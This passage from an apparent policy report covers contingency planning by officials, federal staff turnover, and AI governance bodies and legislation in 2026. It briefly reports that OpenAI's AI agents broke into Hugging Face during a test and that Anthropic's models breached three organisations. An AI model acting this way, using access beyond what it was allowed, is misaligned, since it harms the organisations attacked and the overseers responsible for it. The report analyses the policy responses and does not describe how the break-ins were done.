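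Later in October, William Bundy wrote a 42-page paper of his own, which did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments. Officials first formally discussed the two papers on 7 November, in a working group.

Bundy's paper listed five options, three of which involved negotiations. Thomson recalled that Johnson had asked for the widest possible range of choices after the election, but that his advisers offered him bombing and two alternatives nobody could accept. If Thomson was right, officials had written down more choices than they eventually put to the president, so their control over drafting also let them leave options out.

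A very senior insider prepared the memorandum, and the government did not adopt it. Thomson would say that Ball's colleagues had neutralised him by treating him as the official devil's advocate. A simpler explanation is that most of Johnson's advisers disagreed with Ball, and Johnson sided with them. Thomson acknowledged that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or resigned earlier. Ball left in the autumn of 1966, and the public could not read the memorandum until *The Atlantic* printed it in July 1972. Any count of insiders' plans should include failed proposals like this one.

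### How long do officials stay?

When a new American president takes office, close to 3,000 of the government's top managers leave, because nearly all the previous president's appointees go. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) asked whether career officials leave too. The working-paper version, revised in 2019, uses the records of about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011 and excludes political appointees.

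| Career employees | Share leaving government in an average year | Difference in a new president's first year |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Executive Service (about 7,000 top managers) | 8.0% | 1.6 points higher |
| Supervisors | 5.5% | 0.2 points higher |
| Grades 13 to 15, just below the top managers | 4.4% | Slightly lower |
| All employees | 6.2% | Slightly lower |

The departure rate among top managers rises from 7.7 per cent in other years to 9.3 per cent in the first year, which amounts to about 110 extra departures. Bolton and colleagues suggest that people in the grades below may stay because these departures create chances for promotion.

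Top managers were also more likely to leave when their agency's mission clashed with the president's politics, especially in the first three years of an administration. An estimated 26 per cent left within three years when the president was new, there was such a clash and the agency was low on the president's agenda, compared with 20 per cent when none of these conditions applied. Even in the first group, about three-quarters were still in government after three years.

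*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations. It found strong partisan cycles among political appointees but none in the civil service. The two studies are compatible because Bolton and colleagues found an appreciable effect only in a very small group at the top.

These figures probably overstate how long experts remain useful in a crisis. Bolton and colleagues counted people who left the federal government, not those who moved to another job within it. Thomson wrote that State Department officers typically covered a country for two to four years before a successor took over. A banking specialist could spend twenty years in government and be working on pensions when the banks fail. The data also leave out the Defense Department and many sensitive jobs, where officials do much of the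 secret planning for emergencies.

They also end before the upheaval that began in January 2025. Since then, hundreds of thousands of federal employees have retired, resigned or been dismissed, according to the legal website FindLaw. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disasters, lost thousands of employees. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026) reports that officials in FEMA's parent department had told the agency to plan to halve its workforce. FEMA never carried out the full cut, and in September 2026 a judge ruled the plan unlawful. She relied on rules adopted after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which left staffing levels for FEMA to decide.

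### Making policy officials easier to dismiss

A new employment category called Schedule Policy/Career applies to many of the career officials most likely to prepare or keep a crisis plan. President Trump created an earlier version, Schedule F, in October 2020. President Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump revived it on his first day back in office. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, issued the final rule in February 2026. Under the rule, officials in these posts lose the usual procedural protections against dismissal and the right to appeal it.

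On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order placing about 8,000 employees in the category, far fewer than the 50,000 OPM had first estimated. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 listed positions, and OPM's director said that 97 per cent were at the top grade of the standard pay scale or above. The list includes 137 positions at the Office of Management and Budget, which has 518 employees, as well as epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Bednar, a law professor who opposes the policy, thinks the administration started with a short list to improve its chances in court and will add more later.

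The White House order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, defends the change by calling the power to remove such officials for misconduct or poor performance "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". It also says that agencies will still fill the posts on merit, and that only a quarter of federal supervisors believe they could remove a very poor performer.

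The rule was in force, but opponents had challenged it in several lawsuits. In one of them, Justice Connection (2026) argued on 28 October, in *OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees' Constitutional Rights*, that the rule would let the government dismiss career staff for their political beliefs, and urged the court to decide quickly. In a different dispute, a federal judge rejected the administration's claim that the president's constitutional powers let him dismiss career employees without following civil service law, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge* on 27 October.

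It is too early to know how many people will leave because of the rule. It could affect what officials are willing to say sooner than how long they stay. The officials Thomson described stayed silent to protect their influence, and officials with no right of appeal may also stay silent to protect their jobs. Supporters of the rule could answer that job protections make it easier for officials to obstruct a president's policies, as the Pentagon did with the volunteer force.

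### What are the odds that the expert is still there?

Suppose an expert has the same probability, d, of leaving the post each year. The chance of still being there after t years is

(1 − d)^t.

If d is 0.2, an expert whom an organisation places in a ministry today has a 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, chance of still being there in a crisis five years from now. If d is 0.08, the rate at which top managers leave government, the chance is 66 per cent. If people change posts every three years on average, as Thomson's officers roughly did, d is one-third and the chance is 13 per cent.

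By comparison, the extra departures after an election make little difference. If 7.7 per cent of top managers leave in each of three years and 9.3 per cent in a fourth, 71 per cent remain after the four years. If 7.7 per cent left every year, 73 per cent would remain.

A written plan improves the odds because a successor can take it over. Let s be the probability that a successor adopts the plan as their own and that they are then as likely to leave as the first expert was. The plan now loses its backer only when someone leaves and the successor isn't interested, which happens with probability d(1 − s) each year. The chance that it still has a backer after t years is

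(1 − d(1 − s))^t.

The last column of the table gives the chance that the plan still has a backer when the first crisis begins. It assumes that a crisis has a 10 per cent chance of beginning each year, rather than a fixed date, and that people leave only at the end of a year.

| Arrangement, with d = 0.2 | After 5 years | After 10 years | When the first crisis begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone, nothing written down | 33% | 11% | 36% |
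| Written plan, half of successors take it up | 59% | 35% | 53% |
| Written plan, four in five successors take it up | 82% | 66% | 74% |

A plan's chances improve more if four in five successors take it up than if the expert's own departure rate falls from 20 to 8 per cent. This favours plans held by staff, because an office responsible for a subject will usually appoint a successor and hand over the files. New Zealand's Treasury kept giving much the same advice through years of ministerial resistance.

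Thomson complained about this continuity, comparing State Department officers to museum curators who kept inherited policies intact and passed them on. That habit can preserve a bad plan as easily as a good one, and it protects adopted policies better than rejected proposals. Ball's successor, for example, had no duty to keep pressing Ball's case. The calculation also ignores the chance that the plan will go out of date, as Russia's 500 Days plan did.

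If two experts each have a 33 per cent chance of remaining after five years and leave independently, the chance that at least one remains is only 55 per cent. Political appointees usually leave together, and when they do, the second expert adds almost nothing.

### Can officials use a crisis to get what voters refused?

A plan kept in a ministry's files for ten years may outlast several elections, including some in which voters rejected what it proposes. Its supporters can then bring it out when legislators are frightened and have no time to read it. Voters can't remove the officials who wrote it, and those officials may also be the ones telling ministers how bad the emergency is. Critics of the PATRIOT Act made a similar complaint, though they did not show which of its powers Congress had previously refused.

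The objection is strongest when a crisis changes only how much time or information legislators have. If the crisis also changes the facts, they may have good reason to accept something they once rejected. A parliament that refuses to guarantee bank deposits in a good year isn't being tricked if it agrees during a bank run. But if the measure has little to do with the emergency, its supporters are using the emergency to pass it without winning the argument they lost earlier.

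Defenders of contingency planning reply that it is a public duty. Citizens would reasonably blame a health ministry that had no plan for an epidemic. Having a plan also doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Johnson shelved the first Tonkin drafts, Muldoon refused to devalue, and Congress narrowed the Justice Department's proposals. Governments can publish their plans, let legislators review them in calm years, and give emergency powers an expiry date, as Congress did with many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers.

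Publishing everything would sometimes make the crisis worse, as happened when financiers learned of New Zealand's devaluation advice in 1984. A finance ministry could avoid this by publishing the legal powers it would use and their limits, and showing the sensitive figures only to a legislative committee. Secret review is weaker than public debate, but it would have given Congress a chance to question the drafts of the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution before August 1964.

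A recent American dispute shows the danger and a possible remedy. During the 43-day government shutdown of 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to lay off staff whose programmes it considered inconsistent with the president's agenda. About 4,200 people at seven agencies received notices before a judge blocked the layoffs. The unions won a settlement in September 2026, according to *'Working People Won'*, a report from the left-wing news site Common Dreams. It requires agencies to remove the general authorisation for such layoffs from their shutdown contingency plans. An agency that wants to allow them again must give the unions 30 days' notice and publish the revised plan.

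The layoffs were the policy of an elected president and his appointees, so political leaders as well as unelected experts can use a contingency plan for other purposes. The new disclosure rule also came too late for the employees who had already received notices. It should give unions and legislators time to object before the next shutdown, provided an agency writes down its plans at least a month in advance.

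## Where does AI expertise sit in governments, and where would it matter most?

The American government's AI testing centre lost two directors in about three months in 2026. Collin Burns lasted four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, the same month OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. An organisation that had placed an expert at the head of the centre would have lost its insider just as the first serious incidents began. Even a director who stayed would have had no power to give companies orders, because the centre has none.

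### The main bodies in late 2026

| Body | Parent | Staff and money | Legal powers | Who gets its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | More than 100 technical staff in 2025; about $80 million a year | None; companies give it access voluntarily | Ministers, other departments, the companies it tests |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Commerce Department | Small staff; $10 million a year | None; voluntary agreements | Federal agencies, companies and, recently, the White House |
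| EU AI Office | European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025; paid from the Commission's budget | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can fine companies | The Commission and member states |
| US Super Intelligence Force | White House | Senior officials who have other jobs | None reported; it makes recommendations | The president and his chief of staff |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | A network of existing institutes | Staff of universities and research institutes | None; a separate regulator has them | Chinese officials and foreign counterparts |

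The British figure of $80 million follows from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The British institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It hired senior staff from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. In 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave someone inside the institute access to the country's leader.

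The EU AI Office is the only one of the five that enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. It supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. From August 2026 the Act allows the Commission to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn. The office's contract jobs normally require EU citizenship, which excludes many people who work at American AI companies.

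China separates AI expertise from regulatory power more sharply. An association launched in February 2025 brings together bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and represents China in discussions abroad. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides whether companies may offer chatbots and similar services to the public.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer. He has no background in the technology industry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice-chairmen from the reported charter: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade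 Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, whose agency wrote the rule making policy officials easier to dismiss. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a member, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI "czar" until earlier in the year, co-chairs that council, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence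 chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The charter also lists him as an outside participant in the Force. Sacks gave up his post but still helps shape the advice the president receives, which suggests that his influence depended more on the president's trust than on the job.

### What happened to the American centre?

In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In September 2026, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

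The centre's work changed too. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses the centre, listed five aims: spreading AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, making deployment secure and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list didn't include preparing for an emergency. The centre still tests models for dangerous capabilities, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits the centre's leading role to "unclassified evaluations". It also gives the centre the job of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

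Burns's removal shows a risk of recruiting from AI companies. He had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The administration pushed him out over those ties, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising where Burns had worked. Because a few companies build the most capable models, the people who understand those models best have often worked for one of them, and a leader who distrusts the company may distrust its former staff.

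Fall had a very different background. He had spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and three in the White House science office, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He also left after three months, and the administration gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre as well. By August the centre had stopped publishing its findings on some AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why.

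In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that by early November, officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office.

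Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen. The State Department's study of post-war Iraq went largely unused, partly because another department ran the occupation. The three officials would avoid that problem by working near decision-makers. But if their findings stay private, Congress and outside researchers will find it harder to check what the officials tell the president. The small centre would also have to do without some of its most senior people.

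### Washington

No single American office is responsible for every kind of AI emergency. The arrangements are clearest for cyberattacks, because of an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives most of the work to three agencies. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues instructions for protecting civilian government systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to need special handling.

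The order doesn't mention the testing centre. It requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the order with a draft from May and finds that only the signed version includes Commerce in the consultation. When the White House launched its cyber clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July, it named Commerce, but not the testing centre, as a participant, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

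In a major AI-enabled cyberattack, the first draft of a plan for the president would therefore probably come from the national cyber director's office or the National Security Council staff, using information from the NSA and CISA. Those agencies have many cyber specialists, and the NSA runs the classified tests of AI models. The centre's testers know more about how models behave in general, but they would reach the president mainly through the three colleagues who were due to move. If the emergency involved a biological weapon or a model that its makers couldn't control, the order would give little guidance on who should write the plan.

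Commerce has one strong power of its own, export control. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, and Lutnick lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later. Fall reportedly led talks with the company about restoring access. So the centre's head could help negotiate the end of an order, but the legal power belonged to the department.

### London and Brussels

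In Britain, the Cabinet Office brings ministers together in its briefing rooms (COBR), and a lead department prepares most of the proposals. The AI Security Institute's department would be the natural lead if an AI model itself were the problem. In a cyberattack, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, would provide much of the technical advice. The government can also convene SAGE, a scientific advisory group that includes academics from outside government.

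Most British AI specialists therefore work in a department that might lead the response to a crisis, though not alongside the drafters. They could also prepare draft emergency regulations in advance. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make such regulations without a prior vote, though these lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after thirty days in any case. Regulations restricting data centres or particular models would need definitions that few government lawyers could write in a day without technical help.

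In Brussels, the AI specialists and the people who draft decisions both work in the AI Office. If a general-purpose model became dangerous, the office would prepare the Commission's decision against the company behind it. The AI Act also created a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a serious risk. This gives outsiders an unusually direct route into the process, although the office decides what to do with an alert. National governments remain responsible for their own security, so they would lead the response to an attack on power stations or hospitals.

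In all three capitals, the company that developed a model may know more than any official about what the model did, because the records are usually on the company's computers. Officials may therefore lack the advantage that secret information gave insiders in earlier crises. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to Hindustan Times, the Super Intelligence Force will consider whether American companies should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Without such a requirement, an AI specialist in the White House may have to ask a former colleague at a laboratory what happened.

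### Fellowships and their donors

Several American fellowship programmes bring technical people into government for a year or two. TechCongress, founded in 2015, has placed more than 100 technologists with members and committees of Congress, and foundations pay most of the cost. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a similar programme for scientists since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, concentrates on AI and biotechnology and places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks as well as Congress. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows.

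Horizon's main early donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Critics cited by Politico argued that Horizon's fellows drew Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also thought the licensing rules that some people in this network favoured would protect the leading AI companies from smaller rivals. Horizon replied that it has no policy agenda and that its donors don't choose the fellows or direct their work.

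The criticism applies to other donors too. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies had helped pay for AAAS fellows working on AI in the Senate. Both reports show that Congress relies on outsiders with an interest in its decisions to pay for expertise it has not funded itself. They don't describe a single campaign, because these companies and Open Philanthropy often wanted different things.

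A donor could influence policy without instructing fellows, by funding programmes whose applicants already share its concerns. Disclosure partly helps, because a senator who knows who pays for an adviser can allow for bias, as the leader does in Crawford and Sobel's model. It helps less when the fellow writes the only draft and nobody else in the office understands the subject. Public funding would remove the donor, but the government would then choose the recruits.

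Fellows in Congress aren't insiders by the definition used here, and most would have left before an emergency several years later. In the executive branch, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers federal jobs and guest-researcher arrangements. The June order directed the Office of Personnel Management to expand the cybersecurity branch of the US Tech Force, a federal programme that began in late 2025 and hires technologists for about two years. These routes may produce more insiders than the fellowships do, but Tech Force terms are only slightly longer than the fellows'.

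### Where should the experts go?

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as its chair. Its 2021 final report recommended a technology council under the vice president, a government academy to train technical staff, and more technology specialists in the State Department. Later arguments tend to be for only one of these, or for keeping experts outside government.

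The White House official who defended moving the testing centre's leaders wanted them closer to decisions about AI. New Zealand's experience in 1984 supports the idea that closeness helps when the leader is receptive. Treasury officials with a plan and regular access got much further with Douglas than with Muldoon. But people close to a leader can suddenly lose their influence. Burns lasted less than a week, and Indonesia's economists lost their influence when Soeharto stopped trusting them.

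Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes that the government will appoint "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Some legislators want a firmer legal basis for such experts' work. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to put the testing centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Super Intelligence Force because Congress had not authorised it.

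In Christensen's comparison of tax reforms, economists had the most influence where they were well established in the civil service, which is some of the best evidence so far for career posts. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone consulted it in a crisis. Thomson saw senior officials exclude the State Department's specialists from decisions about Vietnam, even though the specialists' offices were permanent.

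The commission's case for technology specialists in the State Department is strongest if controlling AI requires an international agreement. Haas's Mediterranean study suggests that experts in national administrations help governments carry out such agreements, but it is weaker evidence that experts help get agreements adopted. Each placement would also matter more in an agreement between only the United States and China than in a treaty with sixteen members. If each government has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, as in the earlier example, raising one of them to 95 per cent raises the chance of a deal from 64 to 76 per cent. But a specialist in such talks also represents a government, which may not want the agreement. The testing centre, for example, has been instructed to resist foreign regulation.

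Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee the most advanced models, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. According to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale*, an Albanian summary of an Associated Press report, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice warns that leaving laboratories to police their own models weakens independent checks. That warning would also apply to Hassabis's proposal if the companies controlled the body's budget or appointments.

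The Nunn–Lugar case shows that outside experts can get a plan adopted quickly when they already know someone with the power to introduce it. Experts who can publish may be even more useful for checking claims by officials and companies, which nobody in Congress could do on 7 August 1964. To check such claims during an AI emergency, they would need a legal right to examine the model and its records. Otherwise they would depend on the company for their evidence.

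## Whose proposals were adopted after the AI incidents of 2026?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations, according to Anadolu Agency. By the end of September California had two new laws on AI audits, and President Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord. The United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Of these four responses, only the California laws had clearly been drafted before July.

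### California's audit laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September. SB 813 lets the state approve private organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only auditors on the register may audit an AI system's compliance with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires a company to commission an audit, though having one can help reduce the company's legal liability.

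CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* credits the bills to state senator Jerry McNerney and state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. They introduced the bills in February 2025, seventeen months before the disclosures. The idea behind SB 813 was older. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private firms to regulate AI developers.

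McNerney and Bauer-Kahan were legislators, so they weren't insiders as defined here. Newsom was a possible ally, but it isn't clear that he supported either bill before July. He had vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI announced its support for both bills on the day he signed them, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them.

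The bills might have passed without the incidents. California's legislature works in two-year sessions, so bills from early 2025 had to pass by the end of August 2026 or lapse. Illinois adopted an AI law, SB 315, on 6 July, before anyone had disclosed a break-in.

Newsom's next step looks more like a response to events. On 18 September he signed an order that brought forward some of the new laws' deadlines by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing the approved verifiers inside the leading AI companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government could check.

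### The accord that began at a state dinner

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation the week before between Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026), the two sat together at a dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump.

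Five people confirmed Zuckerberg's role to Politico, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text, but it isn't public which clauses they changed.

The accord is one page long and asks for four things:

1. internal controls on what models can do and whether they access other systems in unintended ways
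2. an internal team to check that those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

The accord has no penalties or timetable. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Zuckerberg could write it quickly because he was partly describing what the industry already did. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

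Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't law. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that a signatory that breaks its promises could still be sued for deceptive practices, and that courts might come to treat the four steps as the normal standard of care. On 2 November the firm was still advising clients to watch for the detailed standards the companies would develop.

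### The regulator that senior officials wanted

Over the summer the administration had considered a stronger measure, an industry-run body that would test advanced models for security risks before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for this kind of body. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary of a Politico report, says that senior officials had taken up the proposal and presented it to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

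In mid-August Zuckerberg told Trump by phone that he opposed the stricter of two proposals for an AI regulator. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had suggested the looser one, a voluntary association modelled on the one that represents film studios. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, points out that neither model would have put the government in charge. The White House said at the time that it was still considering every option. The accord Trump signed a few weeks later created no testing body.

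Senior officials supported the stronger proposal, but it still lost, at least for now. Zuckerberg, who argued against it, held no government post but could speak directly to the president. His access may have mattered less than it seems, because Trump already opposed regulation and, according to Politico, had suggested the call himself. Zuckerberg's aims on this subject were also probably closer to Trump's than those of Trump's own officials, so Trump had more reason to trust his advice.

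### Evaluators inside the companies, and a channel to Beijing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Outside groups had tested these companies' models for years, but evaluators inside a company could see much more of its work.

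The insider claim doesn't apply to these pledges, because the companies were making decisions about their own conduct and didn't need any official's consent. But the idea may have influenced governments. Six days after the essay appeared, Newsom issued an order that raised the possibility of placing verifiers on company premises. The timing suggests he or his staff borrowed the idea but doesn't prove it.

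The American government announced the incident channel on 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi, according to Axios. It is unclear who proposed it. The Washington–Moscow hotline was an obvious precedent, so officials on either side could have thought of the channel without drawing on an outside paper. The channel is an arrangement between the two governments rather than a treaty, and it does not limit what either country's companies may build.

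### What Congress didn't pass

Several members of Congress proposed binding rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill in early June that would have blocked state AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to June, but the act's bill number is higher than that of a bill introduced on 23 July, so June is more likely the date of the draft.

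Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Yet the bill might not have covered the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The poor fit and the short interval suggest that much of the text was written before the incident.

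Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft, which would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, but this didn't change Congress's prospects of acting in time.

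Older proposals did no better. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced models. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published a draft international agreement to limit the training of very large models. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal safety agency. None had a known supporter in the White House.

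Trump's opposition is the simplest explanation for why no binding federal rule passed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cites it as one reason Congress had not reached a consensus. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the incidents gave the bills' authors little extra power, because Trump apparently thought voluntary measures were enough.

The White House had also opposed binding rules in the states. In February it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate, calling HB 286 "unfixable". The bill, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Its text was therefore available in July, but Utah's legislature normally meets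 only from January to March.

### How the cases sort

The table takes July 2026 as the start of the crisis and counts only allies in executive offices.

| Proposal | Text ready before July? | Author's position in July | Known ally by July | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes | State legislators | None | Law |
| White House Accord | No | Head of Meta | None | Voluntary pledge |
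| Embedded evaluators | No published plan known | Head of Anthropic | Not needed | Company pledges |
| US–China incident channel | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Announced; not a treaty |
| Industry-run testing body | Unclear | Head of Google DeepMind, among others | Senior officials, possibly only later | Not adopted |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a draft | Members of Congress | None | Not adopted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably in part | Members of Congress | None | Not adopted |
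| Licensing of developers | In outline | Senators | None | Not adopted |
| Draft international agreement | Yes | Researchers | None | Not adopted |
| Utah's HB 286 | Yes | State legislator | None; White House opposed | Not adopted |

"None" in the fourth column means only that no ally is publicly known. An official in Sacramento or Washington may have supported one of these texts privately for years.

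The California laws are evidence against the strong form of the insider claim if legislators aren't insiders, no official backed the bills before July, and the incidents helped the bills pass. The legislature's timetable makes the last condition doubtful. If legislators are insiders, the California laws are a success for insiders, but the members of Congress and Fiefia are insiders who failed.

We can't test the weak form with this table. None of the texts that were certainly ready had a known ally in an executive office, so we have no prepared plans with allies to compare them with. The proposal for an industry-run body comes closest, but it isn't clear how detailed it was in July or when officials first supported it.

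Some later measures did come from insiders. The Justice Department set up a task force on 13 October to coordinate its AI cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It absorbed another that the attorney general had announced in January, so officials were partly extending work already under way. But the new task force's stated targets are foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraud, so it has little to do with AI agents that break into other organisations during tests.

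### After the midterm elections

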